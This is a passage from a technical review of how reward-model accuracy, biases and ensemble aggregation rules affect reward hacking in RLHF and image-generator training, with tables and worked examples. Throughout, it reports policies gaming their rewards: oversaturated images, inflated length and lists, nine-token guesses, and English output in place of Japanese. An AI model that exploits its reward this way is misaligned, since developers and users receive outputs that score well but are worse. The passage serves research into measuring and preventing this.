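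One possible reason is that Ba and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run. If a run improved and then collapsed, the table shows its result from before the collapse, which could make HPS look better than it is. They say that runs on a single reward collapsed rapidly, and HPS was the first member they removed in joint training. But reporting the best checkpoint should have made ICT look better too, so it cannot easily explain why ICT's rate is so high.

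An image counts as collapsed only if it loses on all four rewards, including the one used for training. The HPS run won on HPS for 88.3% of images, so at most 11.7% could count, while the ICT run won on ICT for only 57.0%, so up to 43.0% could. Among the images that lost on the trained reward, about 26% for HPS and 24% for ICT also lost on the other three. The large difference in collapse rates thus comes almost entirely from how easily training raised each reward. Even images that differed from the originals only by chance would lose on four independent rewards one time in 16, or 6.25%. A low collapse rate can therefore mean only that training raised one score on nearly every image, which successful reward hacking also does.

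The comparison is fairer if it leaves out the reward each run was trained on. On the other three rewards, the HPS run did worst, the ICT run did almost as badly, and the CLIP run did better than both. Only the HP run won more often than it lost. The CLIP and ICT runs had barely raised their own rewards at the reported checkpoints, so their results may reflect slow learning rather than exploitation. Another reason for doubt is that the mean scores and win rates can disagree. The HPS run raised the mean CLIP score from 0.337 to 0.350, yet its images beat the originals on CLIP only 37% of the time.

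Human judgements provide some evidence that accuracy helps. Ten annotators compared images from Ba and colleagues' multi-reward method with images from other generators. They preferred the multi-reward method to the untrained generator in 76% of cases, to the HPS run in 74% and to the HP run in 61%. By this indirect comparison, training on HP clearly improved the generator, while training on HPS barely did. The annotators did not assess the CLIP or ICT runs. Training on HP still led to hacking, and Ba and colleagues' collection of faulty images includes sharp edge artefacts and oversaturated colours from the HP run. ICT produced the mildest faults.

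Four reward models are too few to isolate the effect of accuracy, especially as these also differ in what they measure and in their training data. The most accurate model did best, which is consistent with a benefit from high accuracy, but the second most accurate did no better than the weak ones.

### Nine reward models for filling in pictures

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared more reward models on a different task, inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture to fit both the surroundings and a text prompt. For each prompt, the generator produced 16 candidates, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates formed a training pair for DPO. The study did this with nine reward models and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. GPT-4 then rated the results out of 100 for appearance, structure and match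 to the prompt.

They also checked how often GPT-4 and four of the reward models agreed with people about which of two inpainted pictures was better. GPT-4 agreed 86% of the time and HPSv2 82%, the highest of the four reward models. Ba and colleagues, who call HPSv2 "HPS", classify it as weak, with an accuracy of 72.9%. So whether a reward model counts as weak depends partly on the pictures used to test it and on the other models in the comparison.

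The table shows the change in GPT-4's rating on one benchmark, BrushBench, relative to the untrained generator:

| Reward model used to choose pairs | Agreement with people | Change for BrushNet | Change for FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 82% | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| PickScore | 80% | +3.3 | +0.3 |
| Aesthetic | 80% | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageReward | 77% | +0.9 | +0.2 |

The reward model that agreed with people most often gave the smallest improvement for BrushNet and the largest for FLUX.1 Fill. Repeated ratings of the untrained generators had a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the differences for FLUX.1 Fill are mostly too small to trust. PickScore's advantage over HPSv2 for BrushNet is much larger than that variation.

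Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to biases that suit only one of the generators. HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, detailed and colourful pictures, while PickScore tends to favour darker, simpler and more muted ones. BrushNet's pictures are already vivid, and training on HPSv2 made them unnaturally so. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures are plainer, and the same training improved them. The harm from a bias therefore depends on where the policy starts. A policy whose outputs have too little of some quality can improve for a while under a reward model that always gives higher scores for more of it.

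The bias probably comes from real human choices. Yuan and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs from the data behind HPSv2 and had GPT-4 rate both pictures in each. The preferred pictures scored 4.1 points higher for colour and 3.6 points higher for composition. HPSv2 seems to have learned a tendency that holds for ordinary pictures and applied it to extreme ones. In the data behind PickScore, the differences were close to zero, so human choices explain less well why PickScore leans the other way.

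HPSv2 also gave the clearest case of reward hacking, even though it agrees with people on 82% of pairs. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of candidates per prompt or the number of training samples, scores from HPSv2 and other public reward models rose, but GPT-4's rating fell substantially in the later stages. PickScore held up better, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because the settings chosen by search gave the HPSv2 runs a learning rate 100 times as high as the PickScore runs for BrushNet, and 10 times as high for FLUX.1 Fill. Some of the damage could therefore come from harder optimisation rather than from a worse reward model, although the HPSv2 runs also used a stronger pull towards the initial generator, which may have partly offset the higher learning rate. GPT-4 is also only slightly more accurate than HPSv2 in the researchers' own test, though the garish pictures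 they show support its ratings.

VQAScore failed in a different way. It asks a model that answers questions about pictures whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Training on pairs it chose led to a slightly lower VQAScore than training on randomly chosen pairs, for both generators and on both benchmarks. GPT-4's ratings were about the same either way. The policy was not exploiting VQAScore, since that would have raised the score above the level reached with random pairs. A likely cause is that most of the 16 candidates contained what the prompt described, so the score had little basis for separating them. DPO still treated the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates as a good and a bad example, however small the difference between them.

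### Calibration and the quality of the policy

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because one can check every answer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* compares two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. Both estimate the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the reference solution. One takes this probability from an extra component trained to make decisions, and the other from the model's ordinary next-word probabilities. The first judge is a product of FuturixAI, the company that ran the comparison.

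Each judge trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps. Across the 25,600 answers that each policy produced along the way, the decision judge had an expected calibration error of 0.074, against 0.141 for the ordinary one. It was also slightly better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The policies then took a test of 500 problems:

| Reward used in training | Problems solved |
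|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Decision judge | 76.8% |
| Reference answers | 76.9% |

Roughly halving the calibration error brought at most a modest gain. The better judge led by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +3.1). The researchers make no claim about which judge trains a better policy, because they ran each version only once and testing the same policy twice gave results almost a point apart.

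The training method partly explains why. It takes eight answers to each problem and favours those that score above the average of the eight. If a judge underrates all eight by the same amount, the error cancels. In 57% of the groups, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, so ranking them better could not help. Poor calibration also does not have to lead to exploitation, because a policy gains nothing from errors that lower its score. The ordinary judge underrated answers throughout, with an average reward 0.09 to 0.13 below the true accuracy.

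Overconfidence could be more dangerous, and the decision judge became overconfident when the policy trained only on hard problems. Its average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The policy still improved from 72.2% to 74.1% on the test, though a policy trained on reference answers reached 75.3%. The judge accepted 9 to 10% of wrong answers throughout training, so the policy had not learned to fool it. The run lasted only 50 steps, which may be too few for exploitation to develop.

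### Why accuracy is a poor guide on its own

Accuracy was a useful guide to exploitability in Gao and colleagues' experiments because their proxies had the same task, labels and architecture, so a less accurate proxy was mostly a worse copy of the same reward model. Reward models from different developers can be equally accurate but make quite different errors, and a policy may learn to exploit some of those errors much more easily than others.

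The least accurate reward is not the most dangerous either. Random rewards order pairs correctly only half the time, yet they did no measurable harm in the mathematics experiment. When Yuan and colleagues trained on random pairs, GPT-4's ratings changed by less than half a point. Random rewards contain no pattern for a policy to learn, whereas HPSv2, though much more accurate than chance, has a consistent bias that the policy can follow.

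Accuracy also doesn't measure reward variance, which Razin and colleagues link to the speed of learning. They conclude that a benchmark is inherently limited if it measures only accuracy or ignores the language model that the reward model will train.

Their theory covers policy gradients and does not apply directly to the image experiments. Among Ba and colleagues' four models, HP had by far the smallest spread of scores and ICT the largest, yet training raised the HP score on 90% of images and the ICT score on only 57%. Ba and colleagues passed gradients through the reward model and used an optimiser, Adam, that largely cancels differences in gradient scale, so a small spread matters much less. A developer who wants to predict how well a policy will learn from a reward model therefore needs to consider the optimisation method as well as the policy.

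Benchmark scores such as those from RewardBench 2 are not enough for choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning. A trial run with the intended policy and an independent judge is a more direct test, but it has to be long enough to show any decline in the judge's ratings. In the first, shorter experiments by Yuan and colleagues, training on HPSv2 slightly improved GPT-4's ratings for both generators. The ratings fell only when they scaled up the training.

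## What each way of combining scores does with a weak member

The harm a weak reward model does in an ensemble depends on the aggregation rule, though no rule protects against an error that all the members make. A weak member can overrate a bad output or underrate a good one, and the rules that protect best against overrating often protect least against underrating.

### Five aggregation rules

Suppose that k members score an output and that member i gives it the score rᵢ. Five rules for combining the scores are:

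mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, r₂, …, rₖ

variance-penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

median = the middle score when the scores are put in order

average rank = (rank₁ + rank₂ + … + rankₖ) / k

The variance is the average squared difference between the members' scores and their mean. The developer chooses λ, which is unrelated to the λ of the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues call using the minimum "worst-case optimisation" and using the variance-penalised mean "uncertainty-weighted optimisation". Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) instead. For the average rank, each member ranks the candidates for a prompt, with 1 as the best, and the candidate with the lowest average rank is chosen.

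The minimum and the penalised means are conservative rules, because they lower the combined score when members disagree.

### A weak member that overrates a bad output

Suppose an ensemble has three members and the third is weak. Output A is good, and all three members give it similar scores. Output B is bad, but the weak member scores it too highly.

| | Output A | Output B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
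| Members' scores | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.2, 4.0 | |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.50 | **B** |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | −0.06 | A |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.30 | A |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |

Only the mean picks the bad output. A large enough error by one member can always outweigh the other scores in a mean, so a policy that learns to enlarge the error will keep raising its reward. If the weak member's score for B rose from 4.0 to 5.0, the mean would rise to 1.83, while the minimum, median and average rank would not change. The variance-penalised mean would fall to −0.67, because the penalty for disagreement would grow by more than the mean.

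The variance penalty works here only if λ is above 0.16, and its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the mean by ten and the variance by a hundred, so the same λ would penalise disagreement ten times as heavily relative to the mean. Subtracting the standard deviation instead avoids this problem.

### A weak member that underrates a good output

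Now suppose output C is good but the weak member gives it a very low score, while all three members give output D a mediocre score.

| | Output C | Output D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 2.0, 2.1, −1.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | |
| Mean | 1.03 | 0.50 | C |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 0.50 | **D** |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.00 | 0.50 | **D** |
| Median | 2.00 | 0.50 | C |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | C |

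The minimum and the variance penalty now select the worse output. Conservative rules stop one weak member from inflating scores, but they also let its low scores rule out good outputs. A λ between 0.16 and 0.26 would select the better output in both cases, but a developer cannot know this range in advance.

A veto also changes what the policy learns. Under the minimum, the policy can raise its reward for outputs like C only by raising the weak member's score. The variance penalty has nearly the same effect. Near C's scores, a small increase in the weak member's score raises the combined score by 1.01 times that increase, while the same increase in either of the other members' scores changes it by about 0.02 times that increase or less. Under the mean, each member would have a weight of one third, so the conservative rule roughly triples the weak member's influence and removes nearly all of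 the sound members' influence.

A weak member with large errors in both directions will often set the minimum, even if its scores aren't low on average. Suppose that three members make independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The weak member then gives the lowest score for 44.5% of outputs, the highest for another 44.5%, and the middle one for only 11%. The minimum is therefore the weak member's score about four times as often as the median is.

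The median and the average rank choose correctly in both cases because the two sound members agree. With three members, the median stays within the range of the two sound scores, however extreme the third score is. If the sound members disagree widely, the weak member's score can still determine where in that range the median falls, and two weak members with the same bias can outvote a sound one. The average rank also ignores how far apart the scores are, so a member that barely separates two outputs counts as much as one that separates them clearly.

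Adding a constant to all of one member's scores can reverse a conservative rule's choice. Subtracting 2 from the weak member's scores in the first example gives A scores of 1.0, 1.1 and −1.1, and B scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 2.0. The weak member's predictions about which output people prefer stay the same, but the minimum and the variance penalty now both choose B. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that medians and minimums mean nothing if each member has its own zero point for each prompt. During reward model training, they add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores towards a common zero.

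A developer also cannot tell from the scores alone whether a veto is a mistake. Scores of 2.0, 2.1 and −1.0 could belong to a good output that the third member underrates, or to a bad output that two similar members overrate and the third correctly rejects. The right rule depends on which error is more likely, and the developer can learn that only by checking outputs against another source, such as human judgement.

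### Coste and colleagues: members of similar strength

In 2023, Coste and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for reward hacking in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five smaller reward models, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. They trained the ensemble members on the gold model's labels, either unchanged or with 25% of them reversed to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

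In best-of-n, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all gave a higher final gold score than the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Of the three, only the mean overoptimised, and only with noisy labels. Percentage gains depend on where the gold score's zero is set, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, answers chosen by the ensemble beat those chosen by a single member on about 58% of prompts under all three rules.

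The rules differed more clearly under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) stopped it without a notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 20 times as large, and the final gold score was much lower. The conservative rules also did clearly better with members of only 7 million parameters and noisy labels. Policies trained on the mean beat those trained on single members in 51% of comparisons, against 58% for the minimum and 59% for the variance penalty.

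These results are good evidence that conservative rules help when any member may overrate an output. They provide little evidence about an ensemble with one weak member, because all five members had the same size, architecture and training data, and the label noise weakened all of them equally. Their validation losses differed slightly, but these differences did not predict which members were easy to exploit. In one set, the member with the highest loss did not overoptimise in best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. With members this similar, no single member's low scores are likely to rule out good outputs consistently.

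### Whether scoring too low is safer than scoring too high

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that underrating an answer does less harm than overrating one, which might be a reason for a developer to accept some vetoes. A prompt usually has several good answers, so if the reward wrongly rejects one, the policy can still find another. If the reward wrongly favours a bad answer, the policy may keep moving towards it.

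They tested this by training Llama 3 8B on either the lowest or the highest of five scores. The scores came from one reward model with five output layers, called heads, each trained on a different fifth of the data. Using the lowest score gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks and using the highest did on three, with one tie. Averaging the five scores gave results in between, and performance tended to decline late in training.

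Despite this, Yan and colleagues consider the pure minimum too conservative and recommend a mixture:

reward = w × nominal score + (1 − w) × minimum

The nominal score comes from the head that reports the least uncertainty about the output. The table shows average accuracy after 800 training steps, calculated from the published results for the 15 benchmarks that measure accuracy:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
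|---|---|
| No training | 62.8% |
| Nominal score only (w = 1) | 63.0% |
| Mixture (w = 0.4) | 64.1% |
| Minimum only (w = 0) | 64.0% |

The pure minimum did almost exactly as well as the mixture, so excessive caution did very little harm in this experiment. But the heads shared nearly all their parameters and had similar training data, so none of them was likely to persistently score good answers too low.

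The argument about alternative answers works for the example of C and D if the weak member's low score for C is an isolated error. Suppose the weak member wrongly rejects each good answer independently with a probability of 30%. If five of the candidates for a prompt are good, it will reject all five only 0.24% of the time. The policy loses some good answers but can almost always find another.

The argument fails if the weak member underrates a whole class of answers, such as short ones. That member then rejects every good short answer, and the policy learns to avoid short answers on every prompt. Underrating all short answers has the same effect as overrating all long ones, because only differences between scores affect the choice. Yan and colleagues did not test an ensemble with such a member, and they acknowledge that their explanation of why underrating is safer still needs validation.

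### Different pretraining or only different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues studied which members to combine as well as how to combine them. From their 25 reward models for each task and model size, they built two types of ensemble. One combined five reward models that came from the same pretraining run, and the other combined five that each came from a different run. These are the win rates against the initial policy in best-of-n, as judged by a larger reward model:

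| Reward | Summaries, 220-million-parameter members | Summaries, 3-billion-parameter members | Assistant answers, 3-billion-parameter members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
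| Different pretraining, minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Using members with different pretraining helped in all three columns. Members that share a pretrained model tend to make the same errors, so averaging them removes less of the error. The choice of combining rule made a smaller difference. The mean was best with the larger members, and the conservative rules were slightly better with the small ones.

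The median did well in both worked examples but never came first here. This may be because its errors vary more than the mean's. If five equally good members make independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the combined error is 0.45 for the mean, 0.54 for the median and 0.67 for the minimum. (The minimum is also lower on average, but by the same amount for every output, so this does not affect the choice.) The three rules rank in the same order for the larger members in the table.

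If one of the five members becomes erratic, the standard deviation of the median's error still stays below 0.67 times that of each other member's error. The mean exceeds that level once the weak member's errors are about 2.7 times as large as the others'. The median is therefore slightly less accurate than the mean when all the members are equally good, but much more accurate when one is very bad. This calculation assumes that the members' errors are independent, which is not true of real reward models.

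Ensembles of small reward models reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning but did not prevent it, and the quality of the members mattered more than combining them. For summaries, lowering the KL penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the judge's score from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single 220-million-parameter reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the mean of five such models that had different pretraining. With 3-billion-parameter members, the same change raised the ensemble's score from 0.96 to 2.37.

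### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did not stop biases in the length and format of their policies' outputs. When policies were trained for summary quality with the ensemble, their summaries became about twice as long, and the longest passage copied word for word from the source also doubled in length. Reinforcement learning had greatly exaggerated people's preference for slightly longer summaries in the training data. When policies were trained for factual consistency, their summaries became shorter with every member and with the ensemble. They also contained fewer numbers, because making fewer specific claims reduces the risk of error.

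For the assistant, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50% with three of the five members and with the ensemble, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data were lists. The researchers say all the members agreed on the hacks in the study, but the ensemble's result could also have occurred because those three members outweighed the other two in the mean.

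To see why a different aggregation rule would not remove a shared error, split each member's score into three parts:

rᵢ = quality + s + eᵢ

Member i's score for an output is the output's quality plus s, the error that all members share on that output, plus eᵢ, the error of member i alone. The mean, minimum and median of the scores equal quality plus s plus the mean, minimum and median of the eᵢ, respectively, so none of them reduces s. A penalty on disagreement does not reduce it either, because s moves every score by the same amount and so leaves the variance unchanged. Averaging ranks does not help when the shared error makes every member score a bad output highest, because that output then comes first in every ranking.

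No formula that uses only the members' scores can distinguish between two answers that every member scores the same. If all three members score both an excellent answer and a bad one 4.0, the formula receives the same three numbers each time and must return the same result. Telling the two answers apart requires information from outside the ensemble.

Most shared errors are partial. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, then

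variance of the mean's error = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With a correlation of 0.5, using five members reduces the variance by 40%, and adding more can't bring the reduction above 50%. Finding members that make different errors is then more useful than adding similar ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between members is a good sign of uncertainty for outputs near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but can be too small for outputs far from the data. As the policy moves away from the data, the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, three members might learn to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each extra sentence because people preferred somewhat longer answers in the training data. The minimum then rises by 0.9 points per sentence without limit. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.5, the combined reward starts to fall only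 after 150 extra sentences.

The model used to judge the policy can also share the ensemble members' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the members. When they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, they found more reward hacking. Sample answers from Coste and colleagues suggest that all the members of an ensemble can miss the same error. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. Policies trained on the minimum score and on the variance penalty repeated themselves much less, but placed the same airport 43 and 70 miles away, both much too far. Reward models with 44 million parameters probably contain too little geographical knowledge for any of them to lower the score for such an error.

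A less accurate member can therefore be worth keeping if its errors differ from those of the others. When a low score from it blocks a response, this does harm if the other members were right to score the response highly, but it may be the only protection if they were all wrong.

### Shared backbones, merged models and ensembles of policies

A full ensemble needs the memory and computing time of several reward models. Several heads can reduce both by sharing a backbone, the large part of the network that turns text into internal features. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained a model with three heads and took the lowest score. In reinforcement learning, this gave a gold score similar to that from three separate models.

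This result is hard to reconcile with the benefit of different pretraining. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. They suggest that the results differ because the earlier study used summaries and theirs used general instructions. Another possible reason is that their gold model belonged to the same OPT family as the reward models, so the test could miss errors common to the family. Heads on a shared backbone may vary enough to correct one another's errors, but they cannot correct for a feature that the backbone represents badly for all of them.

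*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) extends the minimum to training without an explicit reward model. It splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a policy on each part with a variant of DPO. The policies share one base model and differ only in small sets of added parameters. Apart from a correction for each prompt, the combined policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it. If one member gives an answer a probability near zero, the combined policy will almost never produce it.

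To produce an answer, the method draws one from a single member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the other members' agreement. The number of draws that is enough to obtain an answer with probability 1 − δ is

log(1/δ) / overlap

where the overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest (corrected) probability that any member gives. For a 95% chance of success, an overlap of 0.5 requires about 6 draws and an overlap of 0.01 about 300. A member that disagrees with the rest therefore makes the system slower as well as more restrictive. In a simplified setting with a finite number of prompts and answers, Barla and colleagues prove that the best ensemble is the smallest one that still guarantees a cautious estimate. Beyond that size, each further member leaves less training data for the others and adds another possible veto. They also report better results than ordinary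 DPO with language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

Merging averages the members' parameters instead of their scores. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copy certain layers of a fine-tuned language model into eight parallel versions, called experts. One expert is always active, and the model selects two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training the model on human preferences, they merge the experts into an ordinary reward model by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The merged model scores outputs as fast as a single model, while an ensemble of four takes about four times as long.

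Fu and Xue used merged models to train policies and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the answers with those of policies trained on four-member ensembles:

| Merged model | Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six selected experts | Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Six selected experts | Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Six selected experts | Variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
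| Four selected experts | Mean | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
| Four selected experts | Minimum | 27.0% | 63.4% | 9.6% |
| Four selected experts | Variance penalty | 16.5% | 73.9% | 9.6% |

The version with six selected experts beat all three ensembles, but the version with four lost to the mean. By this indirect comparison, the mean was the best ensemble rule and the minimum the worst, the opposite of what Coste and colleagues found in reinforcement learning with noisy labels. The members may have been too weak for the minimum to work well. In a separate test on preferences about helpful answers, a single reward model built on the same language model ordered only 44.6% of pairs correctly, and the mean of four reached 55.0%. If every member often underrates good outputs, the lowest score for a good output will usually be too low. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

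Merging did not eliminate reward hacking either. The gold score still fell after its peak, but stayed well above the level reached with a single ordinary reward model. Fu and Xue note that ensembles and earlier merging methods remain vulnerable when their members share biases. The same problem can affect their own method, since all its experts start from the same model and learn from the same preferences. A merged model also gives only one score, so a developer can no longer take the minimum or median of the members' scores, or see where the members disagree.

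None of these experiments deliberately combined strong and weak reward models. Yan and colleagues came closest. They proposed combining five reward models with accuracies from 78.9% to 95.0%, built on different language models. On the same dataset, the most accurate model's scores averaged 6.7 and the least accurate one's averaged −0.03, so the lowest raw score would seldom be the best model's. Yan and colleagues planned to standardise the scores, but did not train a policy on the combination because of the cost.

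## How a weak member disturbs joint training

Ba and colleagues combined strong and weak reward models by training their image generator on weighted sums of ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS. Most of the improvement was in HPS, one of the two weak members, even when the strong members had four times its weight. A weak member can dominate a weighted sum because its score is easier to raise or because its scores vary more than the others'. Ba and colleagues suggest that using a single target for all prompts also contributes, because some prompts can't reach it.

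### One step on a weighted sum

With k members, joint training usually maximises

w₁ × R₁ + w₂ × R₂ + … + wₖ × Rₖ

where Rᵢ is the average score from member i and wᵢ is its weight. Each update moves the policy a small distance in the direction that raises this sum fastest, whether or not every member's score rises.

Suppose an image generator can change in two ways. Better composition raises the strong member's score by 1 point per unit of change. More saturated colour raises the weak member's score by 10 points per unit and lowers the strong member's by 0.2. The table shows what a step of one unit does under different weights (the slopes are invented for illustration):

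| Weights (strong : weak) | Change in strong score | Change in weak score |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | −0.10 | +9.95 |
| 4:1 | +0.22 | +9.17 |
| 10:1 | +0.66 | +6.25 |
| Strong member only | +1.02 | −1.96 |

With equal weights, the step almost entirely increases saturation, and the strong member's score falls while the sum rises by nearly 10. Weighting the strong member four times as heavily reduces the weak member's gain by only 8%. The incentive to increase saturation disappears only at a ratio of 50:1, because the weak member's score rises with saturation 50 times as fast as the strong member's score falls.

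### A reward that is easier to raise

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove that an easy reward can dominate training even when both rewards are valid. They study group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

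In their simplified model, the policy chooses between a careful answer, a brief answer and one that earns nothing. With their example settings, the rewards for correctness and brevity add up as follows:

| Answer | Chance of being correct | Chance of being brief | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |
| Brief | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |

The policy starts with a 45% probability of giving the careful answer and a 5% probability of giving the brief one. The careful answer becomes more likely at first, but the policy ends up giving the brief answer every time. If true quality is 90% correctness and 10% brevity, quality falls to 0.19, compared with 0.83 for the careful answer. The starting probabilities do not affect the outcome. The proof follows the average update and leaves out the KL penalty, which could stop the policy from moving all the way to the brief answer.

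Li and colleagues then trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems. In one experiment they added a reward for answers under 200 tokens, and in another a reward for negative answers, although only about 5% of the problems have one. "Solved" means that at least one of four attempts was correct:

| Training reward | Solved, brevity experiment | Average tokens | Solved, negative-answer experiment | Negative answers |
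|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.0% | 479 | 14.0% | 0.7% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 48.1% | 3.6% |
| Equal weights | 13.8% | 9 | 2.6% | 99.9% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 40 | 4.0% | 99.9% |

Taking the minimum of the two rewards did not help in the brevity experiment. The model again shortened its answers to nine tokens, which leaves room for a guess but no working, and solved 14.2% of the problems. Under the minimum, only answers that are both short and correct earn any reward, and guessing sometimes produces one.

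Lowering the weight fails partly because the advantage is divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose none of eight responses to a hard problem is correct and one is negative. With a weight of w on negative answers, that response earns w and the others earn 0. The standard deviation is 0.33w, so the negative response's advantage is 0.875w / 0.33w, or about 2.65, whatever w is. A small weight therefore works as intended only in groups that contain a correct answer. The larger Qwen3-4B, which solves more problems, kept its accuracy with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the negative-answer experiment (61.6%, against 63.4% for correctness only). In the brevity experiment, however, its accuracy fell to 21.3%.

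The added rewards in these experiments are simple rules that measure exactly what they are meant to, so the collapse does not depend on scoring errors. A learned reward model with a bias that is easy to satisfy could have the same effect, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

An easy reward does less damage if the policy can satisfy it without giving up the harder one. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward neared its maximum within about 100 steps. Correctness dropped during this phase and then recovered, though under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. With a 7-billion-parameter model under GRPO, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME mathematics competition by less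 than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

### A reward whose scores vary more

GRPO adds the rewards before it standardises them, so the member whose scores vary most within a group has the most influence on the advantages. Take four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Strong member | Weak member | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | −1.26 |
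| B | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 | +0.63 |
| C | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 | −0.63 |
| D | 0.2 | 4 | 4.2 | +1.26 |

The weak member's standard deviation is five times the strong member's. The advantages follow the weak member's ranking exactly, so the update raises the probability of D, which the strong member ranks last, and lowers that of A, which the strong member ranks first. Response B is the only one that both members score above average.

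*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for the correlation between a member's score and the advantage. If the members' scores are uncorrelated, this correlation is the member's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed scores. For two members with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation, changes the size of the advantages but not these correlations.

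Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second effect, because the weak member enlarges the standard deviation and so shrinks the strong member's contribution. In the example, the strong member's scores for A and D differ by 0.6. This would become a difference of 2.68 in advantage if the strong member were alone, but in the sum it contributes only 0.63. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the one with the largest scale accounts for 91% of the variance of the sum, although it is only weakly correlated with the other two.

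Two members can also cancel each other completely. Liu and colleagues consider three responses and two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If one reward is 1 for the first two responses and the other is 1 only for the third, the rewards sum to 1 for every response. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from either reward.

A member can have a large spread and carry little information. In an experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, a policy chose among 50 options. Three rewards measured each option's true value with random noise, whose standard deviation was 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively (the second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first). When two options' true values differ by 1, a single reading of the most precise reward almost always identifies the better one, but the sum of all three does so only about 59% of the time. The weak member's random noise made GRPO learn the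 two more precise rewards slowly or not at all, even though it gave the policy no bias to exploit.

Their translation experiments combined a large spread with a shortcut. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and a readability score. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO to translate English into Japanese raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered BLEURT from 0.65 to 0.60. Some outputs were simple English sentences, which avoided difficult Japanese words because they contained no Japanese. With another model, increasing the group from two samples to six worsened the imbalance, raising readability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowering BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64.

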